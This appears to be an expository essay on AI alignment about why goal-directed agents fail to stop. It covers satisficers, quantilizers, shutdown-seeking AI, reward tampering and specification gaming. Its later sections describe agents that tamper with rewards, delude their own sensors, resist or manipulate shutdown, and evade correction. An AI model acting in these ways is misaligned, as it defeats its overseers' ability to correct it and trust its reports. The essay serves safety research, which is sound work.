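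The mistake is the principle, which implies that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that an agent which always waits will press the button.

If the agent uses standard set theory without the principle, it can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. But it also can't justify harmless changes to its own program with this kind of argument, because that would require the same trust in its later self. Fallenstein and Soares call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, and want a solution that doesn't bring the paradox back.

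One partial solution uses a series of systems, each of which trusts the one below it. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify seven changes to itself. In the button case, it could presumably justify seven delays before it reached the bottom level and had to press the button.

A series that goes upwards forever would remove this limit, but it fails if each system trusts the next one completely. Yudkowsky's notes on a December 2013 MIRI workshop report a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that the systems in such a series can be true only of "nonstandard" numbers, which include extra numbers larger than every ordinary number. Roughly, an agent using one of these systems might prove that it will press the button at step N, where N is an extra number that it would never reach.

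Fallenstein and Soares are more hopeful about an upward series with limited trust. Each system trusts the next only about claims that something holds at every time, such as the claim that the AI never destroys the world. The claim that the agent will press the button at *some* time doesn't have this form, so the agent can't use this trust to justify waiting.

One might object that no real agent has unlimited time, and that plenty of sensible reasoning breaks down in infinite problems. A little doubt about its own future conduct would also get the agent to finish. If it thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that its later self will never press the button, waiting is worth at most 0.999 and pressing now is worth 1, so it presses. The broom's doubt about the cauldron has the opposite effect and keeps it working. The agent does need to doubt its future conduct, however, and Fallenstein and Soares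 report that a system that used probabilities instead of proofs had almost the same paradox.

### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline gives the agent a last opportunity to act. Discounting reduces the value of later results by a fixed proportion for each step of delay. The two have different effects:

| Case | With a deadline | With a discount of 1 per cent a step |
|---|---|---|
| Broom with free water | Pours until the deadline | Never stops |
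| Wine worth 1 − 1/2^n on day n | Its owner drinks it on the last day | She drinks it on day 6 |
| Reservoir that doubles | The agent uses it at the last step | The agent never uses it |
| Button | The agent presses it by the last step | The agent presses it at once |

Arbital describes a case in which Mickey wants the cauldron full before 1 pm. If the broom starts at noon and each trip takes a minute, it can pour at most 60 buckets. The deadline means there is a best number of buckets, 60, but pouring that many may still flood the workshop.

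After 1 pm, nothing the broom does can change whether the cauldron was full in time, so pouring and checking no longer serve its goal. But the goal doesn't give it a reason to stop acting either. Arbital points out that a goal with a deadline doesn't by itself forbid the broom from destroying the world after 1 pm.

The deadline also has to be a fixed time. If late success is still worth something, an agent told to fetch milk as soon as possible would fetch it quickly, but might then keep checking that it had really done so, because correcting a mistake would still be worthwhile.

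An agent that discounts presses the button because pressing it now is worth 1 and pressing it at the next step is worth 0.99. It drinks the wine because the wine improves by less than 1 per cent between day 6 and day 7. Discounting doesn't help with the reservoir unless each step of delay at least halves the value, which would cancel the doubling.

The discount doesn't stop the broom, because a small gain is still a gain after discounting. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that sends out space probes and discounts the future exponentially. The resources a probe would bring in after 100 million years are worth almost nothing to the agent today, but so are the resources it would use to send the probe then, because the same discount applies to both. So discounting alone doesn't give the agent a time after which it should stop expanding.

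### When a best stopping rule exists

Mathematicians study such problems in optimal stopping theory. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes its subject as choosing when to take a given action, based on a sequence of random observations, to maximise an expected payoff or minimise an expected cost. The theory began with Abraham Wald's work on how long a statistician should keep collecting observations.

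*House-Hunting Without Second Moments* deals with someone who views houses one after another. Each viewing costs c, and the buyer receives the value of the last house seen. The best rule is to take the first house worth more than a certain value V, which is the value at which the expected gain from one more viewing equals its cost:

expected amount by which the next house exceeds V (counting worse houses as 0) = c

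If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a viewing costs 0.02, then (1 − V)²/2 = 0.02 and V is 0.8. Maximising expected payoff therefore gives the buyer a standard for a good enough house, without anyone specifying it separately. The standard depends on the cost of viewings. If they were free, V would be 1 and the buyer would never stop looking.

A simple rule for deciding when to stop is to compare stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains that this rule is the best one when there is a last step and the problem is "monotone", which means that once the rule favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later step. The rule works for the broom that pays for its buckets, because each bucket adds less than the one before. If there is no last step, the problem must also meet conditions which ensure that setting a very distant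 deadline would barely change what the agent can get. The rule fails for the wine because an owner who follows it with no deadline waits forever and gets nothing, whereas with a distant deadline she would get a wine worth nearly 1.

*Optimal Stopping Under General Dependence Conditions* (1983) quotes a theorem from 1967 by David Siegmund that guarantees a best rule under two conditions:

- the highest payoff that will ever be available, counting losses as 0, has a finite expected value;
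- never stopping pays at least as much as the payoffs approach when the agent stops later and later.

The doubling reservoir violates the condition about the highest payoff, because its value grows without limit. The wine violates the condition about never stopping, because the payoffs approach 1 but never drinking it has a payoff of 0. The button also violates the condition about never stopping, but pressing it at once is still a best choice, so a problem can have a best rule without meeting the conditions.

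The broom with a penalty of 0.0001 per bucket meets both conditions, and its best rule is to stop after six buckets. The broom with no penalty also meets them if pouring forever makes a full cauldron certain and is therefore worth 1. It too then has a best rule, which is never to stop.

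## Thresholds, limited tasks and the wish to stop

A designer could let the broom settle for a plan that is good enough instead of maximising. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), argued that people choose in roughly this way. He doubted that real people or firms come close to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options well, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest.

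One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. If offers come one at a time, she can take the first that reaches $15,000. Simon called such a standard an aspiration level. She may raise it if good offers come easily and lower it if none come. In 1956 he called this way of choosing "satisficing".

The house buyer who paid for each viewing also took the first house above a certain value. But to calculate that value, the buyer had to know how house values are distributed and what a viewing costs. Simon's seller needs to know neither. She would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, and if she has both offers, she can take the higher one. But if she has only the $16,000 offer, she can't tell whether anyone will ever offer more, so she sells.

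Satisficing, like a planner's goal test, ends only the search for a plan. The first satisfactory plan the broom finds might be to pour water until morning.

### Nine paperclips

People who write about AI use "satisficer" for two different designs. Suppose a designer wants an agent to make nine paperclips. She could have it maximise expected utility, with utility equal to the number of paperclips up to a cap of nine. That agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. Or she could count every paperclip and have the agent accept any option whose expected utility is at least 9, which would make it an expected-utility satisficer. It would settle for being 90 per cent sure that it had made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

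Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a short blog post, draws this distinction and is mainly about the second design. Readers explored the difference in the comments with choices like these, where a trillion stands in for a number too large to write down:

| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting at most 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for certain | 20 | 9 |
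| A 90 per cent chance of a trillion, otherwise none | 900 billion | 8.1 |
| One chance in 10^100 of 10^101, otherwise none | 10 | Almost 0 |

The bounded maximiser must take the option with the highest number in the last column, which is the 20 paperclips. The satisficer accepts any option with at least 9 in the middle column, so it could take any of the three, including the gamble that will almost certainly leave it with nothing.

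The bounded maximiser refuses bad gambles but may recount its paperclips forever, while the satisficer can stop counting but may accept the gambles. A designer can combine the two by capping utility at 9 paperclips and having the agent accept any option with an expected utility of at least 8.5. This agent takes the 20 paperclips, rejects both gambles and doesn't need to become surer of its count.

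### Whether a satisficer would become a maximiser

Armstrong argues that an expected-utility satisficer is likely to turn itself into a maximiser if it can rewrite its own program:

1. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches its target.
2. A maximiser with the same utility function does at least as well on average, because it takes the best option at every choice and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
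3. So if the satisficer has a strategy that reaches the target, it will also reach the target by becoming a maximiser and leaving the strategy to that maximiser.
4. The strategy may be complicated, while rewriting itself may be simple.
5. So becoming a maximiser is the easier way to reach the target.

He concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers, unless their programs contain very good rules against this. He allows an exception to the second step where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. One commenter suggested that a satisficer might make only modest demands to avoid provoking opposition, but a maximiser would do the same if modest demands worked best.

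The third step shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, as is any other plan that reaches the target. The fourth step gives the satisficer a reason to prefer this plan only if it prefers easy plans, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't include that preference. If the designer adds it, the agent should also count the effort it will make after becoming a maximiser, which could be enormous.

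A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally the Satisficer is on a game show and wants an expected utility of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9, or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected utility before the toss is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. Choosing between the two prizes at random would raise this only to 8.75. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected utility to 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

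Sally's difficulty comes from deciding one step at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy before the toss and keep to it, she could turn down the 9 paperclips and remain a satisficer. Armstrong takes this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. It does in this game, because only the best strategy reaches the target. If the target were 8.5, both strategies would reach it and she could choose either.

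### What a satisficer does with its freedom

In 2015 Armstrong argued that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. In his example, an agent can reach its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and do nothing else, but it would also reach the target if it wrote a giant Harry Potter fan fiction or sent out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese before pressing it. The designer hasn't told the agent to do the minimum or said what "minimum" means, although people imagine a satisficer doing only what is required.

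A satisficer usually has many acceptable plans, whereas a maximiser rarely finds two that are exactly equally good, so a satisficer's behaviour depends mostly on how it breaks ties. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, as Simon's seller does, its choice depends on the order in which its planner generates plans. If it takes the fastest plan, it is maximising speed, as one reply under Armstrong's 2011 post pointed out. If it takes the plan that requires the least effort from itself, it might create other agents to do the work, as a broom might enchant a hundred other brooms.

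Helpers are a problem even if the satisficer stops. Another commenter noted that building a maximising helper to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to reach a target. The helper may then carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has met its target. In the workshop, the first broom would recognise that the cauldron was full and stop, but its helper would keep adding water.

Making satisfaction last is also hard. The designer could add a rule that the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the target again. According to a reply in the same discussion, the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information.

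### Adding an upper limit

If any plan reaches a satisficer's target, the maximiser's plan does too. Armstrong returned to this point in two 2017 posts. *Agents that don't become maximisers* considers agents that want their expected utility to be neither too low nor too high, and *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* calls such an agent a doubly bounded satisficer. Suppose a broom must keep the expected utility of its plan between 0.94 and 0.96, where utility is 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise. Flooding the workshop would make a full cauldron almost certain, so the expected utility of that plan would be above 0.96.

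An agent that aims for an expected utility within a set range can make cyclic choices. Suppose there are three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. Someone will remove one at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. It wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. If it always takes the better action, it can expect about 8.3, and if it always takes the worse one, about 1.7. But if it takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, it can expect exactly 5, as it could by tossing a coin each time. No ranking of the actions fits those cyclic choices, so no maximiser with settled preferences would make them.

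The upper limit doesn't rule out extreme plans either. Armstrong admits that such an agent could choose randomly between an extreme plan and a useless one. For example, the broom could flood the workshop with probability 0.95 and otherwise do nothing, which gives an expected utility of about 0.95.

An agent might also avoid finding out whether it has succeeded. In an example from the comments, an agent wants its confidence in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and it has a videotape that would settle the question. Its best move is not to watch the tape, because watching would push its confidence out of that range. A bounded maximiser, by contrast, may check its cauldron forever.

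### Tasks

Arbital defines a "task" as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible in a limited part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible isn't a task, because paperclips can be anywhere and more effort always produces more of them. Filling one cauldron by 1 pm has a place, a deadline and a maximum utility of 1, but it doesn't meet the condition of limited effort for a maximiser that has no penalty for using water.

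Arbital's rule accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Since the utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, an acceptable plan must have at least a 95 per cent chance of filling it. The broom therefore can't make up for a low chance of success with an enormous payoff. The rule also doesn't rank the plans that pass, so there is no endless series of better plans to pursue, and the broom can find an acceptable plan, carry it out and do no more.

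But the rule also permits the broom to flood the workshop, since that too gives at least a 95 per cent chance of a full cauldron. If the broom is 97 per cent sure that the cauldron is already full, it may rest or fetch more water. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) mention similar but more serious cases. Shutting down the internet would filter out spam, and killing a patient and destroying all her cells would get rid of her cancer. The usual response is to add conditions such as "and don't kill anyone", but they point out that these conditions need more detail as an AI influences more of the world.

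Arbital therefore treats limits on effort and side effects as further features for the designer to add. It also warns that a program with a limited goal may have parts with unlimited ones. For example, a part of the broom's program whose goal is to make its memory as efficient as possible may keep working after the broom has chosen a plan.

### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the "quantilizer", a design by MIRI's Jessica Taylor that specifies how to choose among good plans. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution (the top tenth if q is 0.1) and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches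 0, it becomes a maximiser over the actions in the distribution.

Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can make an action at most 1/q times as probable:

P(the quantilizer takes a) ≤ P(the base distribution gives a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and adding up gives Taylor's guarantee:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base distribution / q

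The designer doesn't have to know the costs. The proof requires only that no cost is negative, since a negative cost would reverse the inequality.

Suppose Mickey's base distribution describes how human servants would fill the cauldron, and one servant in 10,000 would do it by flooding the workshop. Suppose flooding also has the highest expected utility, because it makes a full cauldron most certain. A maximiser would always flood the workshop, while a quantilizer would do so with probability 0.001 if q is 0.1, 0.01 if q is 0.01, and 1 if q is 0.0001.

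*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a heap of apples in which one is rotten. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good apple, but someone who searches for an extreme one could find the rotten one. The quantilizer can likewise be safe without anyone having checked each action.

The same bound applies to becoming or building a maximiser. If the servants would do this once in a million times, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 will do it at most once in 100,000. MIRI notes that building a maximiser is often an effective way to satisfice, but not necessarily to quantilize.

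A quantilizer has no satisfaction criterion, so when it stops depends on its base distribution. If servants stop when the cauldron looks full, most of the plans it can choose from will stop then too. However, ranking by expected utility favours plans that add another bucket to be sure, so a quantilizer with a small q selects the plans that go furthest to make sure the cauldron is full.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a distribution that people can trust would come from. If most of the top tenth of plans involve seizing the river, the quantilizer will usually do so, which means random choice isn't a safeguard in itself. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules in its results on power-seeking.

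Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when they have to choose repeatedly. With q at 0.1, each choice can make an action ten times as probable, so ten choices can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as probable. A quantilizer that chose a complete plan at the start could make that plan at most ten times as probable, but the number of complete plans grows exponentially with the number of situations they have to cover.

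### When quantilizing helps

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied cases in which a designer gives an agent an explicit reward U and leaves out something else that matters, I. True performance is U + I. People demonstrate the task, and on average their demonstrations lose at most k through the part left out. If I is never positive, so that U never understates performance, then

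expected true performance ≥ expected U − k/q

For example, if k is 0.01 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer loses at most 0.1 on average because of what the designer left out. If the designer chooses the best q, no other strategy has a better guarantee across all cases that meet these conditions. If I has a lower limit but no upper limit, either imitation or maximising gives a better guarantee than anything in between. If I has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

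Carey tested this on three simulated tasks. In each, an agent trained to maximise the explicit reward found a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted:

| Task | Explicit reward | What the maximising agent did | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car to a finish line | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Make a simulated robot hop forwards | Average forward lean | Leant forward and fell over | 3,835 |
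| Play pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The quantilizers had higher true performance than the maximising agents on all three tasks. Only the hopping quantilizer with q at 0.01 did much better than imitation, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the condition for the guarantee. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but this holds only for the maximisers, not for imitation.

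One possible reason is that the quantilizers had to learn from limited samples instead of the full base distribution. A neural network only approximated the top fraction of that distribution, and a smaller q leaves fewer demonstrations to learn from.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how strongly a system optimises is unlikely to be worthwhile as a safety measure, because it would restrict all of the system's planning and execution. The paper describes as more promising a form of training that ignores outcomes beyond a limited time, which gives a system less incentive to learn elaborate long-term schemes. It cites work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with feedback on whether each step deserved approval, prevented language-model agents from cheating over several steps. But a system can fail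 to stop without any long-term scheme, as the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" could keep pouring water if each bucket seemed worthwhile on its own.

### Aspirations

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to give an agent a range of acceptable results instead of something to maximise. The designer chooses one or more quantities to measure and specifies which expected totals are acceptable, called the aspiration set. One example is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. A designer could tell the broom that the probability of a full cauldron must be at least 0.95 and the probability of a flood at most 0.001.

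When there is only one quantity to track, the algorithm first works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals the agent can reach from each state. Any aspiration between these two totals is feasible. At each step, the agent picks a candidate action. If that action would make the expected total too low, the agent also picks one that would make it too high, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities set so that the expected total matches the aspiration.

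Suppose the broom wants an expected total of 10 pails and has two actions, with expected totals of 8 and 14. It takes the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, since 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 14 = 10. If it takes the first, its new aspiration is 8 minus any pails it has already poured. When chance affects the result of an action, the algorithm gives each possible next state its own aspiration, chosen so that the expected total stays the same. The same method works for several quantities, with a region in several dimensions replacing the range.

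Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will fall within the aspiration set if the aspiration is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct. They also assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent never returns to one it has left, and that it always knows which state it is in. The last assumption rules out the doubt that keeps the maximising broom pouring. Their model also specifies that the agent acts until it reaches a terminal state and then stops.

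The guarantee covers only the average result. If the cauldron holds 10 pails, the broom could achieve an average of 10 by pouring 20 half the time and none the other half, without ever filling the cauldron properly. Armstrong described a similar mixture of extreme and useless plans. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that keep the variance of the total low. A limit on the probability of a flood would also exclude the broom's plan, because doing nothing on one occasion can't cancel out a flood on another.

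Many different policies usually meet an aspiration, and Dima and colleagues want to use that freedom to make the agent safer. For example, it could stay close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid states from which it could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against completely minimising any of these measures, such as distance from the default policy, because that would bring back the problems of optimisation. Instead, the agent should choose actions at random, with safer ones more likely. This partly answers Armstrong's complaint about undefined behaviour, but the designer still has to choose the measures and their weights.

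An agent given the aspiration "at least 9 paperclips" starts out as a satisficer. As it proceeds, the algorithm may narrow the aspiration's range until the top falls below what the agent could achieve. From then on, the agent avoids maximising in some situations where an ordinary satisficer might maximise. Dima and colleagues ran numerical tests on small random environments to measure how much computation the method needs, but these tests did not measure how safely an agent behaves with it.

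### Wanting to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes a maximiser whose only terminal goal is to be shut down. People would make it useful by putting obstacles between it and shutdown, then removing them once it had done its work. A broom with this terminal goal would fill the cauldron as an instrumental goal, because Mickey had promised to switch it off afterwards.

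The obstacles can also serve as tripwires. If people are worried about an AI learning to hack, they could put its shutdown button in a safe with a coded lock and offer to open the safe in return for completed tasks. If the AI learned to break the code, it would open the safe and press the button, which would end the danger and reveal the new ability.

Goldstein and Robinson call it "entrenchment" when a maximiser keeps protecting a goal it has probably reached, like the agent that keeps recounting its paperclips. A shutdown-seeking AI can't entrench after it succeeds, because it is no longer running. They also argue, borrowing from Descartes, that it can't wrongly believe it has succeeded, because anything that thinks can be certain that it exists and so hasn't been shut down.

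An agent with this goal stops at the moment it meets the goal, so it is no longer there to judge that it has. This depends on defining shutdown as ceasing to exist. Goldstein and Robinson elsewhere suggest defining it as using less than a certain amount of computing power, which would be easier to specify. Under that definition, an AI could be wrong about whether it had met its goal, because it could misread its own computer use.

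The AI might still try to disempower people before it tries to shut down, if it fears that a failed attempt would be its last. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be riskier than making a reasonable attempt to shut down. That seems right if the shutdown button is within reach, but they propose keeping it out of reach until the AI has done its work.

They also distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown. An AI that wants to be shut down temporarily might set up defences to protect itself while it is off. They think an AI that wants to be shut down permanently may have less reason to entrench itself. But it would have a reason to stop people from switching it back on, and if it regarded its copies as parts of itself, it might try to destroy them too.

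In a well-known objection, Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. It might produce disturbing pictures when they ask for cute animals, or do something much worse. Goldstein and Robinson suggest making bad behaviour a slower route to shutdown than good behaviour, for example by reducing a misbehaving AI's computing power until it can do very little before shutting it down. If the AI still behaves badly, people can shut it down and put better obstacles in the way of the next version. This works for disturbing pictures, but not if the first failure does irreversible damage.

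Soares and colleagues preferred an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses its shutdown button, but this is hard to achieve. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try either to prevent the pressing of the button or to cause it, even at some sacrifice. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, a slight improvement to either can make the agent prefer it. Goldstein and Robinson avoid the need for indifference by having the AI always favour shutdown. They think this would be easier to train, by rewarding the AI whenever it shuts itself down, but they admit that training could go wrong. For example, an AI rewarded for pressing the button might come to care about pressing it, and disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing.

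The AI might also build helpers that don't want to be shut down. If it had to make many paperclips before it could be shut down, specialised helpers could speed up the work. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the AI would want its helpers to be safe for the same reasons that people want AIs to be safe. But people have to live with whatever their machines do next, while a shutdown-seeking AI cares about its helpers only as long as they can hasten or delay its own shutdown. It has no reason to mind if they keep making paperclips once it is off.

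## Specifying a terminal goal: what is written, what is tested and what was meant

Goldstein and Robinson admit that an AI trained to seek shutdown might come to care only about pressing the shutdown button. A similar doubt applies to any terminal goal. If the designer writes "a full cauldron" as the goal, the program tests for some sign that the cauldron is full, and the designer may have meant something different from both.

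In 2015, users of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, argued over what such a machine would actually pursue. Their discussion, *[LINK] Wait But Why—The AI Revolution Part 2*, started from an essay about Tully, an AI that writes cards and tries to improve its handwriting. One commenter couldn't see why Tully would still care about handwriting once it could rewrite itself. The commenter liked mint chocolate ice cream but knew the enjoyment came from a reward circuit in the brain, and argued that anyone who could rewire that circuit would trigger the reward directly and skip the ice cream.

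The other side answered that an AI's goals are entries in a formal language. On this view, a goal is instrumental if its definition refers to another goal and terminal if it doesn't, so making a goal terminal is trivial.

The first commenter replied that the real terminal goal is the output of whatever decides that the machine has succeeded. A robot built to shoot blue things with a laser wants its program to register a hit, and shooting is only a means to that. Spelled out, the argument runs:

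1. A machine that pursues a goal has a part that judges whether the goal is met.
2. The machine acts in order to get a "true" from that part.
3. Changing the world is one way to get a "true". Rewriting the part is another.
4. For a machine that can rewrite itself, rewriting the part is nearly always easier.
5. So the machine will rewrite the part, and the "true" was its terminal goal all along.

The definition determines which goals in the program's list are terminal. It doesn't determine what the machine does, because that depends on how the rest of the program uses the list.

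The weak step is the second premise, because a machine can use its judge in two ways when it compares plans. It can apply the judge it has now to the result it predicts for each plan, or it can predict what the judge will say after the plan has been carried out. Suppose a broom is 99 per cent sure that it can fill an empty cauldron, and could instead rewrite its judge to say "full" whatever happens:

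| Plan | Score from today's judge, applied to the predicted result | Predicted output of the judge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the cauldron | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rewrite the judge and rest | 0 | 1 |

A broom rewrites its judge only if it chooses by the last column. One participant made much the same point about a machine that maximises paperclips, which wouldn't swap its goal for an easier one because the swap would lead to fewer paperclips. Another pointed out that, of the five ways Bostrom lists of giving a machine its values, only reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, makes reward itself the goal. The first commenter objected that all five leave some evaluation of success inside the machine. That is probably true, but it supports only the first premise. A shopper could tick every item on her list without leaving home, but she doesn't, because she wants the food and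 uses the list to check her basket.

A machine that chose by the last column might still be harmful. Participants suggested that it might try to control its surroundings so that nobody could interrupt its reward, or turn the universe into a counter for recording ever larger rewards.

### Observations or the world

An agent can also feed its judge false evidence without changing the judge itself. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. They compare four kinds of agent and argue that three would use the box.

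Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument for an agent that maximises reward. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can expect without using the box, where 1 is the highest possible reward. If it chooses the box, it can expect at least P. If it doesn't, it can expect at most rP + (1 − P). So it will choose the box if

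P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.9, P has to exceed about 0.91. The agent can explore until it is sure enough that the box is there. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

The goal-seeking agent most resembles a broom with a cauldron to fill. It gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Seeing "full" after one step is worth eight times as much as seeing it after four, so the agent uses the box if the box is quicker than the river. An achievement goal with a clear end therefore doesn't stop an agent from using the box if the test for the goal looks only at observations. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. The fourth agent seeks knowledge by looking for observations it thought improbable. It doesn't consistently use the box, presumably because it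 can't surprise itself with observations it has chosen.

Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then scores the state of the world according to that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he thinks they are reasonably happy. Watching a film can change what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

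In one of his two examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. The agent leaves its view clear because, if it covered it with a picture of its choice, it could only guess and its average would fall to 0.5.

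Hibbard takes this to show that, in general, such agents won't delude themselves because they need accurate estimates to get high utility. But his example rewards accuracy directly. A broom gets its utility from the cauldron being full, and once it has nothing left to decide, it may have no reason to care whether its camera works. Its reason for not taping a picture of a full cauldron over the lens is simply that its model includes the picture and predicts that it won't add any water.

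The two ways of defining utility differ as follows:

| Utility depends on | What the broom gains from a fake picture | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Full utility | A description of what success looks like through the camera |
| The estimated state of the world | Nothing, if the model is accurate | A way to find "cauldron" and "full" in a model the agent has yet to learn |

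The designer's task in the second row is harder. Hibbard imagines a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designer has to supply words, pictures or other specifications that the program can match to something in its model, but there may be no match, or several. Hibbard gives two examples but no general proof, and says the method can't work in an arbitrary environment. An inaccurate model also causes more ordinary mistakes. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short companion note, mentions someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it.

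Hibbard also proves that an agent won't rewrite its utility function if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement under its current function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program. The result supports the reply about paperclips, and it applies whether utility depends on observations or on the world. An agent whose utility depends on observations can want the box without changing its goal.

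### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats the two kinds of cheating separately. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, or it can tamper with the information that goes in. The paper's example of the second is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so the car judges its goal met and then stops, in the expected order, although it hasn't arrived.

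Their example of the first is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects it. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. What it does depends on how it plans:

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
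| It maximises the reward it will actually receive | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects both |
| It uses its present reward function and allows for the effect of later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It uses its present reward function and plans as if that function would never change | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| It treats the intended reward as unknown and the user as a source of evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

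The first agent rewrites its goal, as the commenter thought Tully would. The second keeps its goal, like the paperclip maximiser, and it shows the drawback of that reply, because an agent that protects its goal from its own tampering will also protect it from its designer. The third accepts correction only because it plans as if no correction were coming, so it also does nothing to prevent accidental changes to its goal.

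Everitt and colleagues make these claims under assumptions that can fail. For example, they assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Hibbard's remedy for tampering with information is a reward that depends on the agent's beliefs. In a second grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If it still has accurate beliefs about where the real diamonds are, a suitable reward function can reward it for those diamonds and not for the pictures.

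This works only if the reward function can read the beliefs correctly. A neural network's beliefs are long lists of numbers, and two networks can store the same belief differently. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model might store 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. Nobody can specify by hand which of a large network's internal states mean "full", so the designer would probably have to train an evaluator on examples, and the evaluator would make mistakes.

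Suppose the evaluator was trained on many full and empty cauldrons, but never on an empty one with a mirror laid across the brim, and it scores the mirror as "full". A broom that searches for plans with high scores may find the plan of using a mirror. The broom correctly believes that there is a mirror and no water, and it hasn't fooled its sensors or rewritten anything. Everitt and colleagues accept that an agent could game a belief-based reward in this way.

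The objection about the judge therefore still applies, in a narrower form. The broom pursues whatever its evaluator counts as full, rather than the output "true", so any error in the evaluator is also an error in the goal. Basing utility on the world removes the incentive to cheat the sensors, but the designer still needs an evaluator that is right even about states no one thought to try it on.

### What the goal leaves out

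Even a perfect test for a full cauldron doesn't check the state of the floor. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete goal does harm. In its model, a person cares about L features of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only J of them (J < L). The person prefers more of every feature, and the robot's goal favors more of each feature it mentions. Resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible value.

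The paper's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature left out of its goal will be at its lowest possible value. If one weren't, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources for a feature that is in its goal.

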